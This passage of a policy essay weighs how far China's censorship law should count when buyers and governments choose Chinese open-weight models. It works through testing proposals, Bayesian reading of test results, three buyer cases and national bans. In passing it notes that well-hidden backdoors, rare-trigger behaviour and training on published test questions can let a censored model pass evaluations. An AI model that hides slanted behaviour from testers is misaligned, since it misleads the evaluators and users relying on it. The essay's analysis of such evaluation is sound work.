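In a brief published by Stanford University, Meinhardt and colleagues argue that policy should start from a detailed picture of how people use these models. They argue that the outcome depends on who controls the hardware and software that turn a model into a service. Huawei, for example, markets DeepSeek as part of its cloud services in South Africa. A customer there uses an open-weight model but still depends on a Chinese company to run it. A South African firm that runs the same weights on its own servers has much less reason to worry about Chinese law.

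*Test, Standardize, Restrict* (August 2026) proposes turning test results into rules for particular models and uses. The US government would first test Chinese models quickly, preferably with allies, and publish the results. NIST would then write standards covering "ideological alignment with a foreign adversary" and weaknesses such as hijacking and backdoors. The standards would be voluntary at first, but cloud companies and federal buyers could write them into contracts. Finally, the Commerce Department would use the results to decide which models, developers and uses to restrict, under the same powers it used against Kaspersky. Just Security puts the cost of a robust testing programme at $60 million a year.

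A Chinese model could in principle pass these standards, so the plan does not automatically exclude Chinese models. But it predicts that, on current evidence, they would all fail, and its ideological test covers only an adversary's propaganda, not the American government's. The plan also points out a problem with sorting models by use. Code written for a start-up may later end up with a defence contractor, so the use a buyer assessed may not be the one that matters.

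The plan needs public test results, but the US government now publishes fewer relevant ones. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, asked the Commerce Secretary in a letter why CAISI had stopped publishing information about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Without that information, officials who want to restrict a model because of its political answers would have to rely on old scores, tests by companies with a commercial interest in the results, or the home state's censorship law alone.

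### Four questions about a particular use

A buyer can decide how much weight to give the law by asking what its own tests leave uncertain.

The weight given to the home state's censorship law should depend first on how much of the relevant behaviour the evaluator can observe. The less it can observe, the more it has to rely on what it knows about the developer's incentives, and the home law is a large part of that. Refusals are easy to see, but tests can miss omissions and behaviour with a rare trigger. Buyers also shouldn't assume that a well-known host has checked the model. When Microsoft began offering R1, it announced that it had tested the model, but Just Security reports that Microsoft's documentation now leaves customers to evaluate the Chinese open-weight models on its platform.

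It also matters whether the state can change the product after the test. It can if the developer runs the service, but not if a city has already downloaded the weights. Hosting by a third party usually removes this risk too, though the host's contract with the developer may complicate matters. Kimi K3's licence requires companies that sell access to the model and have more than $20 million in annual revenue to make a separate agreement with Moonshot, and customers may never see the terms.

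This question also applies to American services. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed a licensing requirement on Anthropic that covered every foreign person, regardless of country or use. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) called this unprecedented. A customer that used Anthropic's Fable 5 and had employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. A foreign buyer could not have learned from testing Fable's answers that its access might end.

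The buyer should then ask whether the censorship affects the planned use. China's content rules matter a lot for a question about Xinjiang but very little for a sorting algorithm. The subject of a task may not always reveal whether censorship affects it, since political details have sometimes changed computer code and answers about other countries. A buyer can test for these effects in its own work instead of assuming they are always present or always absent.

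The last consideration is whether the buyer can afford a remedy. It might retrain the model, run it locally, send some questions to staff or use another model for sensitive subjects. Running a model locally can be expensive. At half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3's weights alone need 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than any single AI chip holds. If the remedy costs more than the Chinese model saves, the buyer may as well choose a different model.

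One of these answers can settle the matter on its own, so they shouldn't be added up like points. For example, the state may be able to secretly change a service that a ministry relies on. An easy remedy can also make the law nearly irrelevant, even if the model would fail a censorship test.

### What a clean test is worth

Suppose a test catches 80% of censored models and wrongly flags 5% of the others. An evaluator runs it on models from two countries. For the first country, the evaluator estimates that 90% of models are censored, based on a strict censorship law and the record of earlier models. For the second, the estimate is 5%. These starting estimates are called priors. All the numbers here are invented.

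For a model that passes, Bayes' rule gives:

chance of censorship = (prior × 0.20) ÷ [(prior × 0.20) + (1 − prior) × 0.95]

The 0.20 is the share of censored models that the test misses, and the 0.95 is the share of uncensored models that it correctly passes. The result is easier to see with 1,000 models from each country:

| | Prior of 90% | Prior of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Censored models | 900 | 50 |
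| Censored models that pass | 180 | 10 |
| Uncensored models that pass | 95 | about 903 |
| Chance that a model that passes is censored | 65% | 1% |
| Chance that a model that fails is censored | 99% | 46% |

A clean result therefore means very different things in the two countries. In the first, a model that passes is still more likely than not to be censored. The law also affects how to interpret a failure. In the second country, a failure is slightly more likely to be a false alarm than a sign of censorship, so the evaluator should recheck the answers before rejecting the model.

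If the two tests are independent, passing the second makes it much less likely that a model is censored. The second test would catch 144 of the 180 censored models that passed the first, leaving 36, and would pass about 90 of the 95 uncensored ones. The chance that a model is censored would fall from 65% after one pass to about 29% after two.

Repeated tests are rarely independent, though, because a model usually passes the first for a reason that also helps it pass the second. Both tests might cover only famous events, use only English, or rely on an AI grader that misses the same slant both times. A developer may also have trained its model on published questions. If a similar second test caught only 20% of the 180 censored models, 144 would still pass, and the chance that a passing model is censored would fall only to about 61%.

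A more useful second test would have different authors, new questions and another language, and would hide political details in ordinary tasks.

This arithmetic explains part of the disagreement between the first two positions. If a test caught every censored model, a pass would show that the model was uncensored, and the law would add no further evidence. But a pass on a test that could not detect the problem at all, as with a well-hidden backdoor, would leave the evaluator's initial estimate of 90% roughly unchanged. People who trust tests may be thinking about different risks from people who trust the law.

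An evaluator shouldn't base the prior on the law alone. Chinese services under the same rules have blocked very different numbers of questions, so a developer's own record is better evidence where there is one. An evaluator also shouldn't give every European model a low prior. Given Mendès France's results, 5% would be much too low for Mistral Medium answering in Chinese about Xinjiang. The estimate should be for a particular model, language and subject, with the developer's country as one piece of evidence.

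### A coding assistant, a history tutor and a ministry's chatbot

A small company in Lisbon wants to run a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines to help write accounting software. The Chinese state can't change the company's copy, and the work almost never involves subjects that China's content rules cover. Even a 65% chance that the model is evasive about Tiananmen would do the company almost no harm.

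For a company that uses a foreign model to write code, the home state's censorship law deserves very little weight. The security of the code matters much more, and the company's engineers can scan and review the programs, as they should with any model. This assessment changes if the company starts to supply an army. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, US senator Cotton (2026) warned that defence contractors use coding tools from Cursor, whose coding agent is based on Kimi. Contractors may have to follow rules that exclude certain models, whatever their own tests show. Even without such rules, a single hidden flaw in a weapons system could cost far more than a cheaper model saves.

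A history tutor for schools is a harder case, even if the school district runs the model itself. The content rules apply directly to history, and a 14-year-old is unlikely to notice what a fluent answer leaves out. Suppose 20,000 pupils each ask 50 questions a year, and one question in 500 concerns a subject that China censors. If the model slants 40% of its answers to those 2,000 questions, pupils receive 800 misleading answers a year, although about 99.9% of the tutor's answers are unaffected.

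Here the law is a good reason to make political honesty a pass-or-fail requirement. The district should insist on several different tests in each language that pupils use, with history teachers marking the answers. It should test American and European candidates too. Having the tutor answer from approved textbooks may remedy a failure, but the district needs to test that version too, because the model can still emphasise some passages over others. If no affordable version passes, the district could use the Chinese model for maths and another for history. Otherwise, a poor district might lose a useful maths tutor over a subject that the tutor never needs to teach.

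The third buyer is a foreign ministry that wants to use a Chinese developer's hosted chatbot to draft briefings. Its staff would reveal what the ministry is working on with every question. The developer could also change the answers on the day of a negotiation, and no test beforehand can rule that out. The ministry should reject the service because of Chinese law, whatever the chatbot's score. The laws on access to data are reason enough, and the content rules are a further reason because they cover many of the subjects the ministry works on.

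An American hosted service also exposes the ministry to a foreign state, though with better legal protection. The ministry might accept that risk for routine translation but not for trade talks with the United States.

Mendès France reports that Chinese models already run on the French state's computers. If the ministry ran one on its own machines and blocked outside connections, the main remaining concern would be the quality of the answers. Diplomats who know China well might notice slanted answers about it. But they would have less reason to look for omissions in a briefing about Estonia, so the ministry should also test the model on subjects other than China.

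### What governments have done and why

Most government restrictions on Chinese models have been about data and security. By July 2025, Australia, South Korea, Italy, Taiwan, the Netherlands and the Czech Republic had banned government use of DeepSeek or issued warnings about it, according to FDD (2025). The US Navy and NASA had also acted against DeepSeek.

Australia cited an unacceptable security risk to the government, and its home affairs minister described the approach as "country-agnostic". The Czech cybersecurity agency was more concerned that Chinese law could give the state access to users' data. Its warning exempted open-source DeepSeek models that run locally without contacting the company's servers. There would be no reason for that exemption in a ban based on censorship, because a local copy can still give Beijing's account of events.

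The US Congress has gone further for the armed forces. Section 1532 of the annual defence law for 2026 bans the Pentagon from using AI from DeepSeek and its parent, High Flyer. The ban also covers systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. ETO, a group that tracks AI legislation, says the Pentagon had 30 days to remove the banned systems.

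The ban also covers defence and intelligence contractors. Freshfields compares it to the 2019 law that barred Huawei equipment from the same supply chain. GovWin's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* says the Pentagon can grant waivers only for research, national security analysis or mission-critical work, and describes the banned systems as security risks. This jurisdiction-based exclusion depends on who developed a system, so running DeepSeek's weights on a Pentagon server would not obviously avoid the ban.

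A bill introduced in June 2025, the No Adversarial AI Act, would apply a similar rule to all federal agencies, with exceptions for research and counterterrorism, according to SecurityWeek's *Bipartisan Bill Aims to Block Chinese AI From Federal Agencies*. PYMNTS reports that the bill followed an American official's allegation that DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services. That would be a serious reason to avoid the company, but it is unrelated to how the model answers questions about history.

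In a July 2026 letter, Cotton asked the Commerce Department to extend the existing bans to more Chinese models and to stop all federal contractors from using them. He warned of backdoors and insecure code, and said that audits offer only limited assurance. He also argued that a ban would create demand for American alternatives, an industrial argument that would apply even if Chinese models were perfectly honest.

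The administration has considered restrictions that would affect private companies as well. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four options that officials discussed in 2025:

| Option | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Put several Chinese AI laboratories on the Entity List, a trade blacklist | Cut off American access without a licence |
| Publish a security advisory about the laboratories | Discourage American companies from using their models |
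| Let American companies host Chinese models only if they guarantee security and accept liability for breaches | Make hosting riskier and more expensive |
| Use powers over technology supply chains to target Chinese open models | Restrict the models themselves |

Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked all four options. Interest revived after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. By then, some of those officials had left. The liability option is the most interesting for a buyer, because it would let a company use a Chinese model if it was confident enough to pay for a security failure. But it would not address slanted answers that caused no breach.

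The American debate in 2026 also included accusations that Moonshot had copied Anthropic's Fable. *Regulate, Don't Ban* argues that officials should leave such complaints to the International Trade Commission, which can block imports that infringe intellectual property, and not use national security powers. It cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's view that Fable 5 came out too late to have had much influence on Kimi K3. Copying an American model's abilities is a different offence from censoring answers, so evidence that Moonshot did one would not show that it did the other.

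The EU's technical bodies have started with tests. In October 2026, officials confirmed that the cybersecurity agency ENISA and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre were examining Chinese open-weight models (Stanciuc, 2026, *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*). The research centre is also studying leading American and European models. The centre runs the Chinese models on its own secure computers, without special access from the developers, to study their abilities, limitations and risks. A Commission official said safety and security were not the main focus. The Commission has no plans to use the Chinese models in its daily work.

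ENISA is testing what its director calls "a couple" of Chinese models, and it already has access to advanced ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The two bodies are also building a platform where energy companies, banks and hospitals can try AI tools on mock networks, due by the end of 2026. Stanciuc links the tests to a wider worry about how far Europe can rely on foreign AI when it has no top model of its own.

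The officials have not mentioned political censorship. The research centre could add a test for it with little extra work, because it already has Chinese, American and European models to compare. If it asked them all the same questions in several languages and published the answers, a city council could use the results without adopting either Washington's list of adversaries or Beijing's list of forbidden subjects.
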